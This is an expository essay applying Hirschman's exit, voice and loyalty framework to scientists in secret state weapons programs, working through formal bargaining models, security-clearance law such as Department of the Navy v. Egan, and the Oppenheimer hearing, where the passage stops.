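# Exit, Voice and Loyalty Among Scientists in Secret State Programs

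## What are exit, voice and loyalty, and what is a secret state program?

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a short book published by the economist Albert O. Hirschman in 1970, is about what people do when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. Hirschman meant his reasoning to cover a shopper whose make of car has become unsafe, a parent whose child's school is slipping, a union member with poor leaders and a citizen whose government has turned repressive. The book spread well beyond economics. In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa put its citations at more than 30,000, about a third of them since 2015.

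Some scientists and engineers in state weapons and space programs came to think that their organizations had gone wrong, for example because the weapon no longer had a purpose or the system could not do what its sponsors promised. Hirschman's vocabulary suits their situation, but he developed it mainly for customers, who can usually leave easily and complain without fear. Both assumptions need examining before the vocabulary can be applied to a weapons laboratory.

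### Leaving and speaking up

Hirschman's dictionary entry *Exit and voice* (2008) defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. For scientists, exit means quitting a program, or turning down a job in it, because they object to what the program does. Leaving for better pay does not count. Voice ranges from complaining to the section head, to writing memos and petitions, to disclosing information in a newspaper.

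Hirschman thought economists and political scientists each missed one of the ways people respond to dissatisfaction. Economists studied exit and assumed that customers who did not switch suppliers simply put up with the product. Political scientists studied protest and lobbying and overlooked people who quietly went elsewhere. Hirschman especially criticized Milton Friedman, who wanted school vouchers so that parents could express their views of a school by withdrawing their children. He replied that someone with less training in economics might think it more direct for parents to say what they thought.

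People in charge also learn less from exit than from voice. Hirschman's 1974 follow-up to the book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, contrasted the detail that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit." When a scientist resigns without giving reasons, the laboratory director learns that somebody has gone but may not learn even that there is discontent. Hirschman pointed out that when customers switch back and forth between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. If two weapons laboratories traded disaffected physicists in the same way, their directors would see steady headcounts and conclude that all was well.

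Hirschman's best-known argument is that easy exit tends to drive out voice. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (2008), separate two ways this can happen. People who can always leave may never learn to complain effectively, or the alert members may leave while the inert ones remain. Hirschman illustrates the second with schools. When a public school declines, the parents who notice first and care most move their children to private schools, if they can afford it. The school loses the critics best able to tell the principal what is wrong, and its officials may even welcome the lack of complaints. Hirschman suggested that a tight monopoly might serve the school better in such cases, because it would keep the critics inside.

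A laboratory could lose its critics in the same way. The physicist who sees most clearly that a project is mistaken may also be the one with an offer of a university chair. If that physicist leaves, the internal debate loses its best-informed participant, and the colleagues who stay have weaker objections or worse job prospects elsewhere.

Conversely, the argument implies that people who cannot leave should complain more. The evidence weakly supports this. Dowding and John surveyed British users of local public services online and found some sign that "locked in" users complained more than users with outside options. Dissatisfied people complained more in general, but the correlation between satisfaction and complaints across services was modest, at about −0.25 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. These people were complaining about problems such as potholes and bad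 schools, and did not risk their careers by doing so.

### What loyalty adds

Loyalty, for Hirschman, is an attachment that keeps a member inside an organization when leaving would be easy. A member who stays has to live with the organization's decline and so has more reason to do something about it. Hirschman therefore writes that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice." Loyalty delays exit without ruling it out. A loyal member can still threaten to leave unless something changes, and the threat is informative because the member would plainly rather stay.

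The second half of that summary is less certain than the first, because attachment may also keep a member quiet, particularly at work, where managers often see complaints as disloyalty. A scientist in a state program is usually attached to both the laboratory and the country, and these loyalties may conflict. Patriotism might lead one engineer to warn that a missile will fail and persuade another that any public criticism helps the enemy.

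Loyalty is also hard to observe. Dowding and John avoid the psychology by looking for ties that anyone can check, such as whether people grew up in a district or have family and friends there. They expect such ties to make voice more likely relative to exit. Comparable evidence for a scientist would be years of service or a family settled in a laboratory town. It would show that leaving was hard, but not what the scientist felt.

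### Barry's four outcomes

The political theorist Brian Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, criticized the internal logic of Hirschman's book in detail. According to Schoppa, Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome. If members stayed and spoke, loyalty had activated voice, and if they stayed longer than expected, loyalty had delayed exit.

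His more useful objection was that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one. A member decides whether to leave or stay, and also whether to speak or keep silent. The first decision doesn't determine the second, so there are four possible outcomes, and Hirschman had concentrated on two of them. The table shows all four for an imaginary physicist who has come to believe that a new warhead is a mistake.

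| | Keeps silent | Speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | Quiet compliance: finishes the calculations and tells nobody about the objection | Voice from inside: writes to the director against the warhead and goes on working |
| **Leaves** | Silent exit: takes a university post and says that the family wanted to move | Protest resignation: quits and tells the public why, as far as secrecy law allows |

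Some cases fit more than one category. A physicist who explains an objection to the director in private and then leaves without speaking publicly has used voice, but the departure is still a silent exit because outsiders learn nothing from it. People also move between categories over time. Dowding and John expect failed voice to lead to more exit later, and a laboratory career might plausibly run from an angry memo through several years of silence to early retirement. It is therefore safer to classify what a person did at a given moment than the person.

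Hirschman came to accept much of this. He wrote in his dictionary entry that exit and voice are not mutually exclusive, and in 1993 he acknowledged that they had worked together in East Germany. The growing number of people leaving the country in 1989 led others, who wanted to stay, to demand change in the streets.

The top left cell has had the least attention, partly because of its name. Later modelers accepted Barry's point that a member may do nothing, but they labeled doing nothing "loyalty," as Schoppa notes of a 2017 model by Clark, Golder and Golder. By that definition, a physicist who detests the warhead and says nothing counts as loyal. It is clearer to keep "loyalty" for the attachment and to use "quiet compliance" for staying and keeping silent despite an objection. In *The Great Wall of Silence*, a study of authoritarian regimes, Brito Vieira (2020) argues that the neglect of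 silence significantly weakens Hirschman's model and that silence should be a core concept beside exit and voice.

In 1982 Caryl Rusbult and colleagues, psychologists studying how people react to unhappy romantic relationships, added "neglect" to exit, voice and loyalty. Neglect means letting things slide, and employment researchers later applied the term to workers who stay but put in less effort. Allen and Tüselmann (2009), in *All powerful voice?*, argue that studies of employee voice should routinely include exit, loyalty and neglect as well, since power underlies all of them. Neglect matters in a laboratory because it can pass for quiet compliance. If a designer objects to a weapon but says nothing and works on it at half speed, colleagues may put the slow progress down to a hard problem.

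### Secret state programs

A secret state program is a government-directed technical project whose staff cannot freely disclose their work. Laboratories that design nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Space programs range from military satellites that a government barely acknowledges to launches shown on live television.

This kind of secrecy rests on three practices: classification, security clearances and compartmentalization. Classification formally marks information as secret, which makes unauthorized disclosure an offense. The United States, for example, uses three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage officials expect disclosure to do. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. The state grants it after a background check and can withdraw it, and a weapons scientist cannot do the job without one. Compartmentalization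 limits cleared people to the secrets they need for their own tasks. A chemist with a Top Secret clearance, for instance, may not be allowed to know what the metallurgists in the next building are making.

All three affect voice. Classification narrows the audience for objections, since someone who cannot describe the project in public can hardly explain what is wrong with it. Compartmentalization makes objections harder to form, because some members know too little to judge the whole project. Those who do object may be unable to find out who agrees with them. Dowding and John distinguish individual voice, such as a private complaint, from collective voice, such as a petition or a march, which depends on members talking to one another. A rule that forbids colleagues to discuss their work restricts collective voice most.

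### The claim and its difficulties

Together, these ideas suggest that security clearances, dependence on one employer and patriotism made both exit and voice harder for scientists in secret state programs, leaving silence as the default. A scientist who spoke up could lose their clearance, and with it their livelihood. One who left might find few other employers who needed knowledge of warhead design. In or near wartime, leaving or speaking up could also feel like letting the country down.

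Much of Hirschman's own reasoning points against this claim. If voice increases as exit decreases, people who find it hard to leave should speak up more. He argued in 1974 that members with nowhere else to go use voice "with special energy and dedication," citing the activists far from the political center who won George McGovern the Democratic presidential nomination in 1972. He also withdrew his earlier assumption that voice is always a burden, having watched people treat protest as worth doing for its own sake after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970. He expected this wherever the public interest was at stake. For example, customers switch brands when a food tastes bad but complain when it is a health hazard. Nuclear weapons affect the public interest about as much as anything can, so by this reasoning there should have been a lot of protest at the laboratories.

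The claim therefore holds only if speaking up has become difficult or hopeless enough to cancel the extra pressure to speak that comes from having no way out. Hirschman offers some theoretical support for this. Following the political scientist Stein Rokkan, he thought it probably right that attempts to restrict exit and attempts to suppress voice go together, at least while an organization is establishing itself. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021) sets out the disagreement over how exit affects voice as two rival hypotheses about users of health services. One is that more alternatives mean less voice. The other, called "effective voice," is that people speak up less when they have no choice of provider. Working out what happens when both leaving and speaking up are difficult calls for a formal model.

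Scientists can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to secrecy. A public policy, once adopted, benefits everyone who wanted it, so each supporter is tempted to let others argue for it. Hirschman wrote that apparent apathy is often considerable interest combined with the expectation that somebody else will make the effort. A physicist who objects to a warhead and waits for a more famous colleague to protest has quietly complied, but not out of fear of losing a clearance. A case supports the claim only if the evidence shows that the particular deterrents it cites caused the silence.

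The hardest problem is telling silent objectors from people who had no objection. Many scientists stayed in weapons programs because they believed in them or enjoyed the physics, and others knew too little under compartmentalization to have a view. From outside, they all look the same as a colleague who objected and said nothing. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 scientists and three resign in protest. An outsider can't tell from the resignations and everyone else's silence whether 900 scientists objected or only five. If 900 did, nearly all the objectors may have complied quietly, but if only five did, most of them protested.

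Only evidence of a private objection can separate them. A diary or a letter to a spouse, written at the time, is the strongest evidence, and a request for transfer away from a particular task is nearly as good. Memoirs are weaker, because a scientist who regrets a weapon thirty years later may remember doubts that were fainter at the time, or absent. The surviving record also underrepresents silent objectors, since those who spoke up left petitions and hearing transcripts, while many who kept silent left nothing.

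## What should happen when both leaving and speaking up are costly?

In chapter 7 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman asked how the difficulty of joining an organization and the penalty for leaving it change what members do when it declines. Scientists in secret programs often face both. Joining may take years of specialized training, a background check and a move to a remote town, and leaving may mean giving up the only work their training is useful for.

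### Costly entry and penalties for leaving

A difficult entry keeps people quiet at first. Someone who has gone through a lot to get in is reluctant to admit that joining was a mistake, and overlooks early signs of trouble. Hirschman took this idea from psychology. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put some students through an embarrassing initiation before they joined a discussion group. Those students rated a dull discussion more favorably than students who had joined easily.

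Hirschman also predicted that, once the decline is too obvious to explain away, the people who gave up the most to join may start complaining later than others but more fiercely, because they have the strongest reason to make that sacrifice worthwhile. He designed an experiment to test this with the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder, which forms appendix E of the book. It is unclear whether anyone ran it. Nobody seems to have published a result, and Hirschman mentioned none in his 1974 survey of the research his book had prompted. The later outburst is therefore still a conjecture, although the early silence has some laboratory support.

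Penalties for leaving can range from the loss of a livelihood to the loss of life. They mainly take away the threat of exit, which Hirschman considered one of a member's strongest means of influence. Few people will believe a threat to leave when leaving would ruin the person making it. If the organization might also punish the threat, the member won't even mention leaving.

The outcome depends on how people joined. Families and nations penalize leaving heavily, but most people belong to them by birth. Hirschman thought that belonging as of right might embolden members to speak, which would partly make up for the missing threat of exit. Criminal gangs and totalitarian parties demand a lot from people who join and punish those who leave, and he thought they could often repress both exit and voice. They then lose two ways of learning that something is wrong. A weapons laboratory in a democracy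 fits neither group well. It is hard to enter, like a totalitarian party, but its staff are also citizens with a birthright to criticize their government.

Hirschman suggested in 1974 that a state can control only two of three things: how much people leave, how much they speak up, and how much repression it has to use. Fidel Castro wanted little dissent and no all-powerful secret police, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of Cubans leave. Stalin stopped both exit and voice, and repression grew to a scale that Hirschman thought Stalin had surely not fully intended at the outset. Stalin's successors limited repression but kept the borders shut, and got more open dissent than they had planned for. Hirschman did not want to make too much of this "theorem," but it suggests that a government unwilling to jail its physicists will have to accept some resignations or some protest.

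### Public evils

Leaving can also be unattractive for reasons unrelated to penalties. A public good, such as clean air, reaches everybody whether or not they paid for it. Hirschman pointed out that organizations also produce public evils, and he named atomic bombs among them. Nobody can fully exit from a public evil. A driver can get rid of an unsafe car by selling it, but a physicist who quits a bomb program still lives in a world with the bomb.

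Scientists who leave a weapons program still live with the bomb, but so do those who stay, so this alone would not keep anyone at work. The member must also believe that the organization will behave worse without them. A senior designer might think, for example, that he is the only person in the room arguing against a larger warhead. A customer leaves when a product gets bad enough, but decline gives someone like that designer more reason to stay. Hirschman's imagined member reasons that "the worse it gets the less can I afford to leave."

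The reasoning is sound if both beliefs are true, but it is also very convenient. A designer who stays for the salary can give the same explanation, and may believe it. Scientists also have difficulty checking from inside whether their presence restrains the organization, because they cannot see what would have happened if they had resigned.

Hirschman thought the real choice in such cases was between speaking from within and resigning in protest to speak from outside. A scientist who leaves and campaigns against the weapon has not tried to escape it. Secrecy law may prevent scientists from speaking out after they resign.

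### A game between a scientist and the leadership

Hirschman's verbal argument leaves open how the costs of leaving and speaking up combine. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned his framework into a mathematical game in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Their players are a citizen and a government, but the model can also be applied to a physicist and the leadership of a laboratory.

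The leadership begins by taking something from the physicist. It might, for instance, move her from basic research to a warhead that she thinks is a mistake. The game sets the value of this disputed benefit at 1, and three other quantities decide what follows:

- E is her exit payoff, or what leaving is worth to her compared with staying silently, which counts as 0.
- c is her cost of voice, which is always above 0.
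- L is what it is worth to the leadership to keep her, also always above 0.

She moves first and can leave, stay silent or speak up. If she speaks up, the leadership either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she can leave or stay. There are five possible endings.

| Ending | Physicist gets | Leadership gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and keeps silent | 0 | 1 + L |
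| She speaks up and the leadership gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks up, the leadership ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks up, the leadership ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting from the last decision. Suppose the leadership has ignored her complaint. She bears c whether she stays or leaves, so she leaves only if E is above 0. If it is, Clark, Golder and Golder say she has a credible exit threat.

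One step earlier, the leadership can work out what she would do. If E is 0 or less, she will stay even if ignored, so the leadership ignores her and keeps both the disputed benefit and the physicist. If E is above 0, she will leave if ignored. The leadership would then get 1, compared with L if it gives way, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. In the paper's terms, a leadership with L above 1 is "dependent" on this particular person, and any other is "autonomous."

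In her first choice, the physicist never speaks up if she expects the leadership to ignore her, because she would lose c and gain nothing. If she expects it to give way, she speaks up as long as E is no greater than 1 − c. She therefore speaks up only if three conditions hold: leaving is better for her than silence, the leadership needs her more than it needs the disputed benefit, and speaking up and winning is worth at least as much to her as leaving.

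Some numbers make the conditions easier to follow.

| E | c | L | How the leadership would answer a complaint | What the physicist does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | Give way, for 2 instead of 1 | Speaks up and wins, because 0.4 beats 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | Give way, for 2 instead of 1 | Leaves silently, because speaking up would bring only 0.2 |
| −0.2 | Anything above 0 | 2 | Ignore her, for 3 instead of 2 | Stays silent, because speaking up would only cost her c |
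| 0.3 | Anything above 0 | 0.5 | Ignore her, for 1 instead of 0.5 | Leaves silently, because speaking up first would only cost her c |

The first two rows differ only in the cost of voice. Once c passes 0.7, the physicist leaves without complaining, although the leadership would have given way if she had asked. Both sides do worse than in the first row. She gets 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the leadership gets 1 instead of 2 because it has made complaining too costly for someone it needed. Clark, Golder and Golder see the same pattern in wealthy people who leave repressive countries when they might have forced a concession.

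The third row shows the quiet compliance that the claim about secret programs predicts. In the game, people who stay are silent only because they have nowhere better to go. A high cost of voice (c) can't produce this silence alone, because a person with a positive exit payoff leaves if c is too high. For a person who can't leave, c makes no difference. The physicist in the third row would stay silent even if c fell from 0.8 to 0.01, because the leadership would still ignore her.

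The threat of losing a clearance, which looks like a cost of voice, could cause quiet compliance in this game only by making exit worse. That could happen if, for instance, every other employer in the field also wanted cleared staff. The game leaves this effect out. A critic bears the same cost c whether she later stays or leaves, so speaking up never damages her chances elsewhere.

Clark, Golder and Golder's definition of exit needs care when the member in their game is a scientist, because it is very wide and covers any withdrawal of loyalty, even working less. By their definition, a physicist who can't resign but can take twice as long over every calculation has an exit, and possibly a credible threat. If exit means only leaving, as it does elsewhere in the study of resignations, the same physicist would look trapped.

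People can also stay silent because they are powerful. In an extended version of the game, the leadership first decides whether to take the benefit. When it depends on someone who could leave, it doesn't take the benefit, because it would either lose the person or have to give the benefit back after a quarrel. A brilliant designer with three university offers might never complain because no director would dare assign her to a project she hated. To an outsider, she looks like any other silent employee. On this account, the most powerful people may be the least likely to use their voice, which makes power hard to observe.

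### What a public evil does to the game

The game in the 2017 article does not account for harm that results from a person's leaving. An illustrative extension could add this by splitting the exit payoff into two parts, E = b − h, where b is the value of the new job compared with staying and keeping silent, and h is the extra harm the physicist expects if she is no longer there to restrain the laboratory.

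Let b be 0.3, as in the first row of the table. If she thinks her departure would change nothing, h is 0 and her threat to leave is credible. If she comes to believe that a less scrupulous colleague will take her place and build something worse, h might be 0.5. Then E is −0.2, which moves her from the first row to the third. Her job offers are as good as before, but her threat is no longer credible because the leadership knows that her conscience will make her stay.

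As the weapon gets more dangerous, she has more to gain from winning the argument, but leaders who are sure she will stay can ignore her however much she cares. In this version, the most conscientious member has the weakest bargaining position. This result depends heavily on her belief about h. If she believes that resigning and speaking publicly would reduce the harm, h becomes negative and leaving gets more attractive as the program gets worse.

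### Petitions that leaders ignore

In the game with full information, scientists never send a petition that leaders ignore. Each side knows the other's payoffs, so scientists who would be refused foresee it and don't petition. But scientists do send petitions that fail, as Leo Szilard and his colleagues did in 1945, so this version of the game leaves something out.

The scientist may not know how much the leadership needs her. Clark, Golder and Golder show that members with a credible exit threat may then speak up because they wrongly believe the leadership depends on them. Under their payoffs, if she would leave after a refusal, speaking up is worthwhile when the chance that the leadership gives way is at least c divided by 1 − E. With E at 0.3 and c at 0.6, she needs to be about 86 percent sure that it will give way. With c at 0.2, she needs to be only about 29 percent sure. Failed petitions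 should therefore be most common where c is low, since people will then speak up even when they think success is unlikely.

That explanation covers only those who leave after the refusal. Someone with no credible exit threat would still keep quiet unless the leadership is also unsure whether she has one. A director who doesn't know which critics could leave may give way to all of them. With L at 2, the payoffs imply that he does so if he thinks at least half of them have a credible exit threat. A trapped physicist can then gain by joining a protest if she hides how trapped she is. Clark, Golder and Golder find that this kind of uncertainty can give influence to members without a credible exit threat, who are "sitting ducks" when the leadership knows everything. If she is also wrong about how much the director needs his staff, he refuses and she stays at work.

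The other possibility is that speaking up is worth something in itself, as Hirschman had come to think by 1974. One reason he gave is that taking part in a movement for a good policy is often the closest available substitute for having the policy. The other is that nobody knows how much protest it takes to stop something, so a person who feels strongly may want to make up for the uncertain result by at least being sure they took part.

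We can add this to the game, again only as an illustration, by subtracting the value of speaking, v, from its cost, c. The physicist with an exit payoff of −0.2 and a cost of voice of 0.6 stays silent as long as v is below 0.6. If v is 0.7, she speaks up, the leadership ignores her, and she stays at work 0.1 better off than if she had said nothing. The cost of voice now affects whether trapped people protest, because the lower c is, the less they need to value speaking. On this account, anyone who protests when the leadership is certain to ignore them must value speaking for its own sake.

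### Do trapped members complain more or less?

The game contradicts Hirschman's view, in chapter 6 of his book, that people with nowhere else to go complain hardest. Clark, Golder and Golder reply that he had the causal order backwards. They think voice works because exit is possible, and that people who cannot leave keep silent because they know this.

Part of the disagreement is about what has gone wrong. Hirschman imagined an accidental decline that managers would want to fix if they knew about it, so complaints help them. In the 2017 game, the leadership has taken something on purpose and already knows that the member minds. Weapons programs contain both situations. A director who wants a missile to work should welcome a warning that its guidance system fails in the cold. The game better fits a scientist who protests that nobody should build the missile, because that scientist gives the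 director little information he can use and asks him to give up something he wants.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Hirschman cited a 1966 survey of residents of Columbus, Ohio, by John Orbell and Toru Uno, which found that Black residents were more likely to turn to political action over neighborhood problems than white residents of similar status in similar areas. He attributed this to the segregated housing market, which kept Black residents from moving. He also cited J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy before the First World War, which found that labor militancy and the socialist vote were higher in provinces with less emigration. Other differences between the provinces, such as land ownership, contributed to the pattern.

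Russian workers in the 1990s behaved more as the game predicts. Many accepted months without wages instead of striking. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, relates their silence to the concentration of unpaid wages among employers who dominated their local labor markets and had little to fear if workers left.

East Germany offers an example for each side. Clark, Golder and Golder point out that its citizens stayed quiet for most of the Communist period and began to protest on a large scale only after Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, which gave them a way to leave. But protesting also became less dangerous that year, when the Soviet Union did not intervene against reforms in Poland and Hungary. Gehlbach notes that either change could have set off the demonstrations. He also cites local data from Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, who found that protest increased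 with emigration where few people were leaving but decreased as emigration rose where many were leaving.

Gehlbach's own model helps to separate the two predictions because members in it have to organize to exercise voice. Members and leaders divide a policy worth 1. If members leave, they get q and the leaders get r, where q + r < 1, so both sides can gain from an agreement. Unorganized members get a take-it-or-leave-it offer of q, just enough to keep them. Organized members can bargain, and they split the gain from staying together equally with the leaders. Their share is then (1 + q − r)/2, but organizing has already cost them w.

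Members organize when the improvement they would gain, (1 − q − r)/2, is worth more than w. Suppose r is 0.2. If the exit payoff q is 0.6, unorganized members get 0.6 and organized members get 0.7, a gain of 0.1. If q is 0, unorganized members get 0 and organized members get 0.4. People with good alternatives are treated better whether or not they organize, but trapped people gain four times as much from organizing. A better exit option therefore makes voice more effective once members have organized, but also makes them less likely to organize. Much of the disagreement between Hirschman and his critics comes from confusing these two effects.

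Gehlbach's model distinguishes loyalty that makes leaving painful, which he calls an exit tax, from loyalty that makes people readier to fight for change, which he calls a voice subsidy. If organizing costs 0.2 and patriotism lowers the exit payoff from 0.6 to 0.2, members who would have stayed silent now organize, because the improvement they can win, before the cost of organizing, has risen to 0.3. They win a share of 0.5, which leaves them 0.3 after that cost, half of the 0.6 they had before. Patriotism has made them worse off, though an observer who judged it by the amount of protest would think it had strengthened them.

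Leaders in this model always want to make organizing harder, but they may not want to block exit, because members who can't leave will settle for less but are more likely to organize. East Germany's government, for example, pushed some of its loudest critics to emigrate while it suppressed protest at home. A laboratory director might similarly want to help a persistent critic find a university post. Compartmentalization also raises w by keeping colleagues from sharing what they know.

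Schoppa reads both formal models as saying that voice has no power without exit. That describes Clark, Golder and Golder's 2017 game well but fits Gehlbach's model less well. In Gehlbach's model, members with an exit payoff of 0 still win 0.4 if they organize, because he assumes that organized members can bargain and doesn't ask whether they would really leave. In the 2017 game, the leadership has to consider whether they would. The 2017 article does not explain how groups form and deals only with people who have no need to organize or have already done so.

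Schoppa sees group formation as central to politics. When people can't escape a serious hardship, such as a fivefold rise in the price of water, each can see that others are in the same position and may join a protest once a few have begun it. Staying also gives them time to build the friendships that make organizing possible. A government can learn from early protests how badly a policy hurts, so it may back down long before anyone could overthrow it. People who would find it moderately hard to leave have less reason to organize, but leaving isn't easy enough for them to frighten anyone by threatening it. Schoppa expects leaders to be responsive when leaving is very easy, least responsive when it is moderately hard, and responsive again when it is impossible.

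On that view, scientists with mediocre job offers would be in the weakest position. Specialists whom only one laboratory could employ would be better placed, particularly if the laboratory had trouble replacing them. Hirschman made a similar point in 1974 about a manufacturer that has spent money training a specialized supplier. Both would lose by ending the relationship, so both have a reason to complain and negotiate.

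But Schoppa's argument assumes that voice has a modest, fixed cost, so it doesn't settle what happens in a laboratory where a critic may lose a career, and where the friendships he relies on exist alongside rules against discussing work. In Gehlbach's model, too, trapped members keep quiet if the cost of organizing is high enough. With an exit payoff of 0 and r still at 0.2, they keep quiet whenever w is above 0.4.

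The two formal models both predict that trapped people will stay silent when speaking up is very risky, but they differ on what would change that. Suppose a program keeps its staff as dependent as before but relaxes its secrecy, so that they can talk to one another and complain at less risk. Gehlbach's model predicts more protest once organizing is easy enough. The full-information game of Clark, Golder and Golder predicts continued silence, because the staff still have nowhere better to go. Comparing technical programs that have similar employers but different degrees of secrecy would give direct evidence on which prediction is right.

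Such comparisons have a poor record so far. Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000), in a review also titled *Exit, voice and loyalty*, found the results of three decades of research "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive Hirschman's idea had been. They thought his scheme was less simple than it looked, and that researchers had to separate different aspects of exit, of voice and of the ties behind loyalty before they could derive testable predictions.

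In Gehlbach's model, w is the cost of organizing a group. He sets aside the lone complaint, which needs no organizing. A physicist might be free to write a frank memo to her section head but unable to gather ten signatures. Exit also has degrees. She could refuse one task, transfer to unclassified work in the same laboratory, join a rival laboratory or leave weapons research altogether. Her payoff might be positive for transferring but very negative for leaving weapons research. If she can transfer, she has a credible threat against a director who needs her on the warhead, even though a count of resignations would not include her.

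## How did security clearance make speaking up costly?

In the game between a physicist and her director, the cost of voice was a single value, c, and complaining did not affect what she could earn elsewhere. At a weapons laboratory, that cost came from several separate rules, some of which also hurt the critic's job prospects elsewhere.

### Partial facts and secret objections

Compartmentalization leaves a critic knowing only some of the facts and few of the people who might agree with her. If she argues that a warhead is a mistake, her manager can always dismiss her by replying that she hasn't seen the whole picture, and she can't show that he is wrong.

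*Working with Secrets*, a page by the New Mexico disarmament organization Los Alamos Study Group, excerpts interviews from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book about the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. A young Los Alamos designer who was hoping to leave complained to Rosenthal that his group's work got no peer review. "People can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows," he said.

A scientist's objection can also be classified itself. Under the American Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it secret. A physicist who writes down at home why a bomb might go off by accident may therefore have created a secret document. Arguments about policy are safer, but it is often unclear whether an argument reveals secrets, and an official of the laboratory or its sponsor decides.

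Review before publication gives the employer something close to a veto. Reviewers are supposed to look only for secrets, but an author can't easily tell whether they are concerned about security or dislike the argument. Publishing without approval is expensive even if the text is harmless. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, yet in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it.

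Disclosing secrets can be a crime under the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows prison terms of up to ten years and has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. But sending a memo to a cleared superior breaks no secrecy law, so the threat of prosecution mainly deters people from going public. The possibility of losing their clearance deters scientists from complaining inside the laboratory.

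### Losing a clearance

The leading American case on clearances involved Thomas Egan, a laborer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy could not move him to another one and dismissed him.

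Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny his clearance. The Board could check only that the job required a clearance, that the Navy had actually denied it, and that the Navy had followed the proper procedure. The Court reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting what someone might do, which outsiders without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly review. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and an agency may refuse one for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as having relatives in a hostile country.

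*Department of the Navy v. Egan* matters to dissenters because it lets an agency dismiss them without proving its case. An agency that dismisses an employee for misconduct must show the Merit Systems Protection Board that the charge is more likely true than not, but it can dismiss one for lacking a clearance on the basis of doubts that the Board cannot examine. A scientist who suspects that she lost her clearance because of a critical memo has to persuade the agency that revoked it. White (1988) argued in dissent that existing law already protected secrets while allowing employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

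Later readers have often stretched the ruling. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress studied how more than 180 judicial decisions treated it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), he found that officials cited the case for sweeping presidential powers, although it began as a question about what Congress had meant in a statute. The Court left Congress free to provide for fuller review. Courts have also disagreed about whether people can sue when they believe an agency denied a clearance for an unconstitutional reason (Federation of American Scientists, *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*).

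In the previous section's game, the leadership could give way to a complaint or ignore it. If it also controls clearances, it can revoke the critic's, which shuts them out of this job and every other job that requires a clearance. This hits long-serving scientists harder, because they can't list classified projects on a public résumé. One scientist told Rosenthal, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." Losing a clearance is much less of a threat to a physicist who has a university chair waiting.

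### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, did not depend on a security clearance for his living. By 1953 he ran the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and only occasionally advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In 1949 he had chaired the committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent.

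The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month. *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) listed the charges. Most were about his Communist friends and relatives and his membership of left-wing groups, including the Consumers Union. The most serious involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him around the beginning of 1943 of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before reporting the approach and then lied to security officers to protect Chevalier.

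In the remaining charges, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, and had kept opposing it after President Truman approved it. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had circulated the advisory committee's reports to senior Los Alamos staff to turn them against the project, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. In Hirschman's terms, Nichols was treating both voice and encouraging colleagues to refuse the work as signs of a possible security risk.

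Oppenheimer could have left silently, as Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had raised the possibility of Oppenheimer ending his consulting contract. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him*, Oppenheimer (1954) answered that he did not want to keep an advisory post if nobody needed his advice, but he would not accept the suggestion that he was unfit for public service.

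A three-man board chaired by Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the army, heard the case in private in April and May 1954. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) counted 40 witnesses, including Oppenheimer and his wife. According to a *New York Times* tally, 30 of the other 38 said he was not a security risk, five said he was, and three were not directly asked. Only Borden called him disloyal. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that Oppenheimer was loyal but that he would "feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands."

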